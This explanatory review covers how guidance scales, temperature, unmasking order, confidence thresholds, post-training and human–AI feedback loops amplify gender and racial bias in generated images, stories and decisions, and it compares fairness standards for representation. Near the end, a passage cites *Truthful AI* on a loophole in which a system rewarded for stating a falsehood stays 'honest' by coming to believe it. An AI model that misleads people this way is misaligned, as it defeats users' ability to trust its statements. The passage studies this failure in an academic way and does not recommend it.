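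## How generation settings make a bias larger

The GPT-5 test forced a single answer, which is an extreme case, but ordinary settings can also exaggerate a majority. A generative model can learn the proportions in its data correctly and still produce more skewed output, because the program that turns its probabilities into a picture or text often favours likely results.

Many of these programs raise the probabilities to a power greater than one and then rescale them to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 25% and "he" 75%, or odds of 1 to 3. Squaring these probabilities makes the odds 1 to 9, so "she" falls to 10%. This could explain the gap between training data and output in the engineer example, even if the model had learned its data perfectly.

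### Guidance in image models

The guidance scale controls how strongly an image model follows the prompt. Higher settings produce pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims for as:

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)^w

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", x is a picture, y is the prompt and w is the guidance scale. The first term, p(x), is the probability of the picture without a prompt. The second, p(y | x), measures how well the prompt fits the picture. When w is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the model follows the proportions it learned for that prompt. Default values of w are higher, such as 4 for FLUX.2 and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3.

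Suppose a model generates equal numbers of pictures of women and men without a prompt, and "engineer" fits each picture of a man three times as well as each picture of a woman.

| Guidance scale | Women to men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 to 81 | 1.2% |

Real models usually change less than this. The example assumes that the prompt fits all pictures of one gender equally well, but some pictures of women fit "engineer" better than most pictures of men do, and guidance makes those more likely too. A model's pictures also follow the formula only approximately. In FLUX.2, women's share of the pictures of an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average across guidance scales from 1 to 5.

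Kim and colleagues split the total bias into two parts:

total bias = guidance bias + model bias

Model bias is the group's share at a reference scale minus its target share. Guidance bias is the share at the user's chosen scale minus the share at the reference scale. With a target of 50% and a reference scale of 1, the invented model has a model bias of −25 points. Raising the scale to 2 adds a guidance bias of −15 points, for a total of −40 points.

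Correcting the model at one guidance scale doesn't remove the bias that comes from guidance. Kim and colleagues tested two methods that rebalance Stable Diffusion 1.5 at its default scale of 7.5. When they varied the scale from 2.5 to 12.5, women's share of an occupation still moved by an average of 13.2 percentage points with the first method and 19.3 with the second. Fitting a separate correction for each scale increased the first method's variation to 30.6 points.

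An experiment with coloured digits gives the clearest evidence that guidance itself causes the change. The researchers trained a small image model on handwritten digits, with 20% to 80% of the examples of each digit coloured red. With guidance off, the output was about 2 points from the training data, and the gap widened as guidance increased. They then guided the model with a separate program that scores how well a picture fits a digit. When they trained that program on data with the colours reversed, the same image model amplified the colours in the opposite direction.

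### Why guidance can favour men

Most text-to-image models apply guidance without a separate scoring program. At each step, they make one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, then exaggerate the difference between them. This pushes the output away from whatever the model tends to show without a prompt. For example, if the empty prompt produces mostly women, guidance pushes the output towards men.

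Suppose the empty prompt produces 60% women, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Two jobs are equally unbalanced at a guidance scale of 1, but in opposite directions:

| Job at a scale of 1 | Minority at a scale of 1 | Minority at a scale of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three men to one woman | 25% women | 6.9% women |
| Three women to one man | 25% men | 14.3% men |

For the first job, the odds of a woman are 1/3 at a scale of 1, so the prompt must fit women 2/9 as well as men (1.5 × 2/9 = 1/3). At a scale of 2, the odds fall to 1.5 × (2/9)², or 2 to 27. For the second job, the prompt must fit women twice as well as men, so the odds at a scale of 2 are 1.5 × 2², or 6 to 1. This again assumes equal fit within each gender. At a scale of 2, a job with exactly 60% women would stay at 60%, while one with 55% would drop to just under 50%.

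Kim and colleagues found this pattern in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, using four prompts for each of 25 occupations with American workforce data. They estimated that guidance has no effect when the share of women is 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of tests on male-majority occupations, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of tests on female-majority ones. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 were 75.0% and 70.8%, which are too close to show much, but where the majority grew, it grew by an average of 8.4 points in male-majority occupations and 5.2 points in female-majority ones.

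When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the neutral points moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between the genders narrowed. This is stronger support for their explanation than the correlation alone. They can't tell why the empty prompts lean female, because the companies don't publish their training data or methods. They suggest that developers may have rebalanced the genders during training. If so, an effort to show more women reduced their share in many jobs at the settings people normally use.

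### Keeping group shares fixed

For group shares to stay fixed at every guidance scale, the scores for how well the prompt fits each picture must have the same distribution in every group, a condition known as strong demographic parity. Equal averages aren't enough. Suppose every picture of a woman scores 0.5, while half the pictures of men score 0.2 and half score 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so they keep equal shares at a scale of 1. At a scale of 2, the scores are squared, so the women's average is 0.25 and the men's is 0.34, which raises the men's share to 58%. Kim and colleagues prove that strong demographic parity keeps the shares fixed in guidance's target distribution, but they prove it for the pictures actually produced only in an idealised case.

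Their correction, StayFair, approximates this condition. For models that use an empty prompt, it shifts the numbers representing that prompt along a line between "male" and "female". The full version generates pictures at several guidance scales and searches for the shift that keeps the shares most stable across them.

StayFair reduced the average variation across guidance scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points in FLUX.2, and from 19.3 to 9.4 points in one of the rebalanced versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Picture quality scores barely changed. But the correction leaves most of the model bias in place. FLUX.2's average distance from an equal split at its worst guidance scale fell only from 44.3 to 36.0 points.

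The search is also slow because it needs many pictures for each prompt. A quicker version estimates the shift from ten pictures, but it had less effect and sometimes shifted the prompt in the wrong direction. For race, StayFair reduced the variation in Stable Diffusion 3 from 20.2 to 16.0 points. Stronger guidance does not always favour the majority, since it sometimes reduced the largest racial group's share of the pictures.

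### How many steps the program takes

Other settings besides the guidance scale affect how noise becomes a picture. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained models unchanged and varied the number of steps and the amount of random noise added during generation. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", men's share of the pictures rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Women's share fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of what it had been.

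Picture quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped growing, so developers might be able to reduce bias with little loss of quality by using fewer steps. However, this test covered only one occupation. It also doesn't show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data, because the researchers did not try to match captions with the prompt.

Using small models trained on pictures with a known bias, researchers could compare the bias in the output with the bias in the training data. The same model's output was less biased than the data with few generation steps and weak guidance, but could be more biased with many steps or strong guidance.

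Roos and colleagues expected random noise to produce more of the rare pictures, but in these small models bias increased with noise. They suggest that most paths from noise lead to common kinds of picture, so a random jump is likely to land on one of those paths. They also suggest that taking few steps causes early errors that can lead to rarer pictures, which later steps then clean up. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

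### Language models that fill in blanks

Most language models write one token after another. If the program draws each token using the model's own probabilities, the output will match those probabilities over many texts. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, often several at a time. The program therefore has to choose which blanks to fill first, and this choice can affect who appears in a story.

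In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with stories about people in 60 occupations. Before filling any blanks, LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a manager being a woman. When it filled the blanks using its default rule, the manager was a woman in only 21% of its stories about managers.

LLaDA makes the bias larger partly through how it chooses which words to keep. At each step, it proposes a token for every blank, keeps the most probable proposals and draws the others again later. If "she" has a probability of 40%, it comes up less often than "he" and is also less likely to be kept when it does. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely pronoun by about 2.3, which would reduce "she" from 40% to 22%.

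That can't explain the missing female managers, because "she" was the more likely pronoun for them. The order in which the program fills the blanks also matters. It starts with the ones it can fill most confidently, and in LLaDA those early words tended to make a male character more likely. The researchers tested this on prompts where the model gave women and men roughly equal chances. When they filled the blanks before the first pronoun in the usual order and the rest at random, 69% of the characters were men. When they filled those earlier blanks at random too, 49% were. Filling four blanks at a time instead of one is faster, but it raised men's share on such prompts from 55% to 80%.

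The temperature setting also contributes. A temperature of T raises the probabilities to the power of 1/T, so the researchers' usual setting of 0.5 squares them. They measured amplification as the slope of the log-odds in the model's stories against the model's own log-odds, where 1 means no amplification. The slope was 1.80 with LLaDA's default rule for choosing which blanks to fill. It was still 1.53 with a rule that did not depend on the proposed tokens, so the low temperature probably caused much of the amplification. But raising the temperature did not solve the problem. The default rule's slope stayed above 1.4 even at a temperature of 1.3, and the other rule's slope reached 1 only at temperatures where the writing became poor.

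Che and colleagues solve this by choosing the main character's pronoun first and then filling in everything else. This brought the slope down to 1.04 in LLaDA and 1.05 in Dream. When they aimed for equal numbers of women and men instead, they came within 1.4 points of the target in both models, and the stories became more fluent. Specifying the gender in the prompt also met the target, but about 3% of those stories described the character's gender as unusual, compared with under 0.5% by default.

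### Choosing the most likely answer

As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely option. Some software is designed to work this way. Decision models, for example, are language models that give a probability for each option in a list so that an application can act on the top one. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six of them: Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe AI, and five open models.

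In one test, the models had to guess whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child had written a phrase. Eight of the phrases contained no clue to the writer's gender. For these, Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but when its most probable answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time. That figure would have been 100% if the probability had always been 0.59, but the probability varied with the phrase and the wording of the question. When Havinga added the option "can't tell", clef-flash chose it for all eight phrases. An application could therefore avoid much of this bias by including that option.

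The effect on decisions about people was much smaller. Havinga used 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and changed the person's gender while keeping age and race the same. Five of the six models gave women a slightly but significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men. The average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. The sixth model, Liquid AI's d1, showed no significant difference.

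Changing the person from a man to a woman changed between 1% and 3.5% of each model's top answers, usually from no to yes in most models. Such small differences in probability affect a decision only when it is very close. If "yes" has a probability of 49% for a man and 51% for a woman, the top answer is no for him and yes for her. At 80% and 81%, it is yes for both. An average difference in probability therefore doesn't show how many people would get a different decision.

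Makers of decision models advise that applications act only on confident answers. Havinga tested TypeSafe's example threshold, which requires a probability of at least two-thirds when there are three options. The test used 570 questions about gender from BBQ, a benchmark that asks which of two people fits a description. The text gave no evidence either way, so the right answer was always "unknown".

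| Model | Answers naming a person | Stereotyped share | Answers above the threshold | Stereotyped share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-switch (IBM) | 347 | 76% | 212 | 85% |
| clef-flash (Cloudflare) | 190 | 76% | 79 | 85% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 124 | 72% | 30 | 67% |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 43 | 81% | 16 | 100% |

Jev never named a person. Kev, the remaining model, sometimes did, but none of those answers passed the threshold. The threshold reduced the number of stereotyped answers in every model in the table, but in three of the four it removed an even larger share of the answers that went against the stereotype. For granite-switch, stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180, while answers against the stereotype fell from about 83 to 32. The application would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would follow the stereotype.

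### Post-training and typical answers

Training can also strengthen a default before anyone chooses a setting. Clef-flash's answer was "girl" for 85% of the phrases that contained no clue, compared with 51% for the model Cloudflare built it on. The two models' answers were in different formats, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters contribute to this narrowing because people tend to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, each pair responding to the same prompt and having the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if it was more typical, meaning that a base model gave its text a higher probability.

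*Verbalized Sampling* models the raters' preference as a reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability in the base model)

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Post-training looks for answers with a high reward but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength of β. Among equally good answers, the result is:

new probability ∝ (probability in the base model)^(1 + α/β)

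The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Any positive value makes the power greater than one, as with strong guidance. If α equalled β, the power would be 2, and an answer's share could fall from 25% to 10% even if it was as good as the others. The ratings are good evidence for the direction of the effect but don't establish its size for gender, because they measured helpfulness and β varies between models.

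Small differences in reward can also produce a dominant answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that this kind of training makes the odds of the higher-reward answer grow exponentially with the difference in reward. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that answer ends up with a 73% share when β is 0.1 and a 99% share when β is 0.02. A preference held by a slight majority of raters could therefore become the model's answer almost every time.

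Dierking and colleagues trained three language models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side for nearly all new questions, even on subjects left out of the training. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Naming a country in the prompt might therefore help less after heavy, one-sided training. Companies usually train for many goals at once, so the effect may be weaker in their models.

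Other studies found narrowing that directly affects social groups. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a standard method of training on preferences pushed models towards a single answer when the goal was to match a target share of women and men in each occupation. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), researchers adjusted pictures to score higher with programs that predict human preferences. With two of these programs, a varied set of pictures converged on white subjects.

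But post-training does not always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can also vary more than the data it should match, depending on the model and the data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that base models can also converge on a few answers on certain prompts, so some of the narrowing may come from pretraining.

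Post-training can also move a default in a new direction. In Gadhia's test of OLMo 3, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Narrowing could explain part of the rise, because the base model already favoured women in many of the occupations. It is less likely to explain the contrast in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025). GPT-2 XL, released before heavy post-training became common, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist, while GPT-4o wrote mostly about women. However, the two models learned from different data, which may also explain some of the difference.

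Users can recover some of the lost variety by changing the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of one. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. But recovering the base model's variety also brings back its bias. If post-training had reduced the share of women among engineers in a model's answers from 25% to 10%, a full recovery would only bring it back to 25%.

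## How bias grows when AI output is fed back to models and people

Bias could grow through two feedback loops. In one, a skewed picture or story generated by a model ends up online and becomes synthetic data, meaning model-generated training data, for a later model. In the other, people who see the picture or story may change their judgements, such as their idea of what an engineer looks like. If those people then created training data, the next model could learn the bias from them too.

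### How a small exaggeration can compound

Even a mild generation setting could have a large effect if models kept learning from each other's output. Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in a model's training data, and the model generates text at a temperature of 0.9. This raises the probabilities to the power of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and lowers women's share to 22.8%. If the next model learns that share exactly and uses the same temperature, the effect repeats:

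odds after n rounds = (starting odds)^(1.11^n)

After five rounds, women's share is 13.5%. Results from real models would differ, since the example assumes that a single word determines the person's gender and that no new human text enters the data.

Rare cases can also disappear by chance. If a batch of synthetic biographies happens to contain no male dietitians, a model trained only on that batch gets no examples of them. Researchers call the damage from this kind of training "model collapse". The model's text gradually loses its rare features and drifts away from what people write.

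### Models trained on their own biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested whether social bias grows in the same way. They used a Qwen language model that is tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions but not between women and men. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training, and this continued for five rounds.

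The researchers generated the text in two ways. With seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so on average it wrote just over half of each text. With few-shot generation, they gave the model three human biographies as examples, and it wrote a whole new one. They also used two training regimes. In the recursive regime, they kept training the same model from round to round. In the iterative regime, they started each round from the same earlier model, so only the generated text carried over between rounds.

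To measure bias, they gave the model human-written biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between two professions, such as attorney and paralegal. The equal-opportunity gap for a profession is the percentage of men's biographies that the model gets right minus the percentage of women's. If it recognises 90% of male attorneys but only 70% of female ones, the gap is 20 points. The overall gap combines all 28 professions:

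overall gap = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₂₈²) / 28]

Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight. The table shows the overall gap in the recursive regime and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the control, the model kept training on the original human biographies.

| Extra rounds | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Control: gap | Control: MMLU |
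|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points. In the control, four more rounds on human text left the gap slightly smaller, which is the best evidence that synthetic text caused the rise. A second bias score, SoFA, measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement depends on the gender it mentions. It doubled from 0.509 to 1.020, but the researchers give no SoFA score for the control.

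Much of the rise in the gap came from two professions. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in men's favour, as the model became far more likely to mistake women than men for paralegals. The gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points in women's favour, because the model more often mistook male nurses for physicians. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen only from about 13.0 to 15.6 points. A third test, CrowS-Pairs, showed no lasting increase in bias. The model picked the more stereotypical of two similar sentences 57.8% of the time before the synthetic rounds and 55.6% after them.

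### Whether bias rises before quality falls

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of declining quality appear, so developers could easily miss it. Part of their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With seeded text in the recursive regime, perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model usually predicts its own writing more easily than other people's. Perplexity also improved in the control, to 12.01, while general knowledge got worse.

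The MMLU scores are a better check. In the first round with seeded text, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely moved, which fits the claim. General knowledge declined in later rounds. Synthetic text may not be the main cause, because the control's score had fallen almost as far by the fourth extra round. Training only on biographies seems to make a model forget other subjects, whether or not the biographies are synthetic.

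The few-shot results fit the claim less well. The gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and then fell to 13.45, close to where it started, so a developer who checked only the final round would have missed the rise. By that round the model did no better on MMLU than guessing among four options, and it identified fewer professions correctly. The gap may therefore have shrunk because the model was failing, rather than because it had become fairer.

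The iterative regime supports the claim better. With few-shot text, the gap rose from 13.18 to 18.90 over five rounds, while the MMLU score fell only to 37.31. With seeded text, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, when the gap rose to 17.51. It was 17.92 in the fifth. The results have no margins of error, and the gap sometimes moved by three or four points between rounds, so small differences may be noise.

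These experiments show that training on synthetic text can increase a gender bias in a small model. They can't show how quickly this would happen in a commercial model, which has far more parameters and learns from much more varied text. Companies can also filter synthetic text before using it. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping enough human data in the training mixture prevented or reduced model collapse. But model collapse is a loss of quality, and the same mixture might not stop social bias from growing.

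The direction of the bias could also differ. Post-training made OLMo 3 write about women more often, so a model trained on its stories might learn that tendency instead of a male default.

### A loop that may level off

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* that repeated generation can also reduce bias. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sets of 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model wrote five new instructions from each, then did the same with the new ones, for three rounds in total. The researchers didn't retrain the model, so the experiment shows what happens when a model reuses its own text, not what a new model would learn from it.

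The sets started with different levels of bias. One measure was the share of instructions whose meaning was much closer to typical examples for one gender than for the other. This share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the least biased set and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% in the most biased set. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model moves text towards its own level of bias, about 11% to 13%. The direction of the changes fits this, but after three rounds the most biased set was still far above that level. A simpler measure, which counted stereotypical pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the least biased set and hardly changed in the most biased one.

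If models do have such a level, choosing unbiased starting examples would help only for a while. Kattamuri and colleagues added gender-swapped versions of the instructions in each round, such as "male nurse" beside "nurse". They then trained a simple classifier on the results, and its average bias score fell from 0.207 to 0.018. That score is hard to interpret, though, because without the swaps it was highest for the text that had started with the least bias.

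### People who learn from a biased system

A design that includes both people and a model comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. It has three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
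2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. It answered "sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged groups of faces, saw the classifier's answer after each judgement and could then change their own. Their first answers went from 49.9% "sad" before they met the classifier to 56.3% while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the last block.

People in the third stage gave their first answer before seeing the classifier's answer about the same faces, so they had picked up its tendency rather than simply copying its answers. When the researchers replaced the classifier with people, the final group showed no significant change.

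The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If the answers are unrelated to the faces, always choosing the more common answer gives the fewest errors. When the answers were accurate apart from the same three-point bias toward "sad", the classifier's bias stayed at three points.

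Glickman and Sharot also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated pictures in sets of three, for 1.5 seconds at a time, and the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Participants knew that the pictures were meant to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as a hint about the expected answer. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

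### Advice that strengthens or reverses a stereotype

The same kind of influence can also work against a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 participants, who chose the character traits that best fitted each face in photographs of strangers. Earlier raters had scored every trait by how strongly it was associated with women or men. The researchers calculated a participant's bias as the average score of the traits chosen for men minus the average for women.

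Participants first did the task alone and showed a stereotypical bias in every group. They then did it with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system analysing the faces, but the researchers had chosen the recommended traits in advance. The system highlighted these traits in the first two experiments, and GPT-3.5 turned them into short descriptions in the other two.

Participants' bias grew when the recommendations matched the stereotypes. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, so people chose typically male traits more often for women than for men. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 had more freedom over the wording and people chose the neutral traits less often.

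Allan and colleagues calculated that, in the second experiment, 46% of the bias in stereotypical advice appeared in people's choices, compared with 29% for advice against the stereotype. They interpret the lower figure as resistance, but the calculation doesn't subtract the bias that people started with. If both kinds of advice had moved people equally far, the figure for stereotypical advice would still have been higher, because people already leaned towards the stereotype. The acceptance rates are more specific evidence of resistance. People accepted typically male traits for women about as readily as typically female ones, but were less willing to accept typically female traits for men.

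The experiments show how people respond to biased advice, but not how biased GPT-3.5 is, because the researchers supplied the traits. All the photographs showed young white adults. The advice was on the screen while people chose, so the results don't show that anyone's beliefs changed afterwards.

### Hiring with a biased assistant

Biased advice can also affect who gets a job interview. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans, covering 16 occupations. Each decision involved five male candidates. Two were white and two were from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read the résumés and choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from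 one group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied the average preference for white candidates that they had measured in three real language models, or reversed that preference. For severe bias, they recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates.

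| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
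| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Under moderate bias, participants' preferences did not differ significantly from the system's. Under severe bias they did, but people still favoured the recommended group in 85% to 91% of cases, and severe bias moved them further from their unaided choices than moderate bias did. For high-status jobs, severe bias for white candidates raised the share of choices favouring them by 41 points, compared with 26 for moderate bias. A later commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), therefore overstates the resistance when it describes people as pushing back against severe bias. Some of the remaining 9% to 15% may also have been carelessness, since any departure from a completely one-sided system looks like resistance. The University of Washington (2025) suggests,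 more cautiously, that people may recognise the bias but not strongly enough to cancel it.

Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices in some conditions. Taking a version of the Implicit Association Test beforehand seemed to make people choose against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

The conditions of the experiment probably made people especially easy to influence. The qualified candidates were so similar that following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one, and the participants were online volunteers with no stake in the result. A recruiter who saw a clearly better candidate might ignore the system more often. Wilson and colleagues also discarded about a third of the trials, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations.

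### How much of the full circle researchers have observed

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that a feedback loop already exists. In their account, biased output shapes people's decisions, the results enter the text and ratings that train the next model, and bias builds up with each generation of models. An article by the hiring researchers for Brookings, an American think tank, also warns of such loops in hiring, policing and education. Research supports some steps of this loop much better than others.

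| Step | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| From people's judgements to a model | A classifier exaggerated a small bias in people's answers (Glickman and Sharot) | That models trained on broad web data do the same to the same degree |
| From the model's output to people | People's choices shifted in experiments on faces, traits and hiring | That the shifts last and are as large in everyday life |
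| From people to new training data | GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike | That enough altered writing and decisions reach training data to matter |
| From new data to a more biased model | Synthetic biographies widened the gap in a small model (Proskurina and colleagues) | That data from people influenced by AI has the same effect |

The commentary's evidence for the human part of the feedback loop is the hiring experiment, which did not follow what happened after participants made their choices. The commentary also cites findings that hidden biases are stronger in newer models, but growth in model size could explain those findings without a feedback loop.

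Even if every step occurs, bias will keep growing only if enough of it survives each full turn. Let g be the bias in people's judgements after one turn divided by the bias before it. If g stays the same, then after n turns:

bias = starting bias × gⁿ

If each turn multiplies bias by g, a g of 1.2 would make the bias two and a half times as large after five turns, and a g of 0.8 would shrink it to a third. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the bias was about 3 points in the first group and 6 in the last, which would make g about 2. But the last group saw 300 answers from a single classifier, while people outside a laboratory also learn from many other sources. The researchers did not train another classifier on the last group's answers. If they did, and showed its answers to more people, they could measure g over a second turn.

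## Three standards for representing groups fairly

Developers can change the share of women in a model's pictures by adjusting its training data, its settings or the prompt, but first they have to decide what share to aim for. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, compare three answers, using the request "Generate ten pictures of CEOs":

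- **Proportional equality:** groups appear in their real-world shares. About 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, are women, so one picture in ten shows a woman.
- **Uniform equality:** groups appear in equal shares, so five pictures show women.
- **Substantive equality:** under-represented groups appear more often than their real share, to counter disadvantage. Richter and colleagues' example has ten women in ten pictures, but their analysis counts any number above five.

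Some results fall between these standards, such as three women in ten, which is more than the real share but less than half. Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain in *Generative Discrimination* (2024) that "substantive equality" also has a broader meaning in legal theory, where it covers harms such as stigma and humiliation that equal treatment alone can't resolve.

Sets of pictures vary by chance, so a model that follows the uniform standard will show exactly five women in ten pictures only about 25% of the time. An auditor therefore needs a rule for how far a set can be from the target and still pass. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* found that many studies name a target but give no such rule.

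### One model, opposite verdicts

Audits of occupations often use the proportional standard because labour statistics are available. Richter and colleagues found that audits of other subjects, such as facial expressions, typically use equal shares because they have no statistics to compare with. They found researchers discussing substantive equality for images, but no audit that used it.

Recent work still divides in this way. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares pictures with the American census, while *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for rebalancing pictures, aims for 50% women and 20% for each of five racial groups. The first paper acknowledges that its measure requires an assumption about the desired distribution. This acknowledgment is useful because, according to *Operationalizing Fairness*, researchers mostly don't justify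 their targets.

The choice can reverse an audit's verdict. Gupta and Brown's results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium include one occupation that is close to equal shares and another that is close to the American workforce:

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the pictures | Distance from workforce | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74% | 55% | −19 points | +5 points |
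| Construction worker | 4% | 0–3% | −1 to −4 points | −47 to −50 points |

The model does well on teachers and very badly on construction workers by the uniform standard, and the opposite by the proportional standard. The substantive standard is harder to apply to the teachers. Men are under-represented in teaching, and the pictures include a larger share of them than the workforce does, but it isn't obvious that male teachers suffer a disadvantage that pictures should counter.

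### Truthfulness and honesty

A fair picture of a profession need not be an accurate one. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define two standards for what AI systems say:

- A truthful system states something only if it is true.
- An honest system states something only if the system believes it.

Richter and colleagues extend these ideas to images. They call output truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model learned from its data. Fairness is a separate question of which distribution the model should show.

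In the invented engineer example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 20% of the workforce. If the model learned its data exactly, only showing 25% women would be honest, and only showing 20% would be truthful. Showing 50% would be neither, though a developer might think it the fairest choice. If a high guidance scale lowered the share to 10%, the output would also be neither, and no one would have decided that 10% was fair.

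Honesty is a weak guide to representation because developers choose the training data. If they rebalanced the data until the model learned that half of engineers were women, it could honestly show women as 50% of engineers. Evans and colleagues describe a similar loophole: a system rewarded for stating a falsehood can remain honest by coming to believe it. They prefer truthfulness partly because people can check a system's statements against the world without working out what it believes.

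Truthfulness is also hard to apply to pictures. A picture of a female chief executive isn't false, since such women exist. A set of pictures can mislead only if the viewer takes it as a sample of real chief executives, which someone illustrating a novel might not do. Evans and colleagues' broader version of truthfulness helps because it also rules out misleading people with true statements, so a thousand pictures of male chief executives could violate it even though each one shows a believable person.

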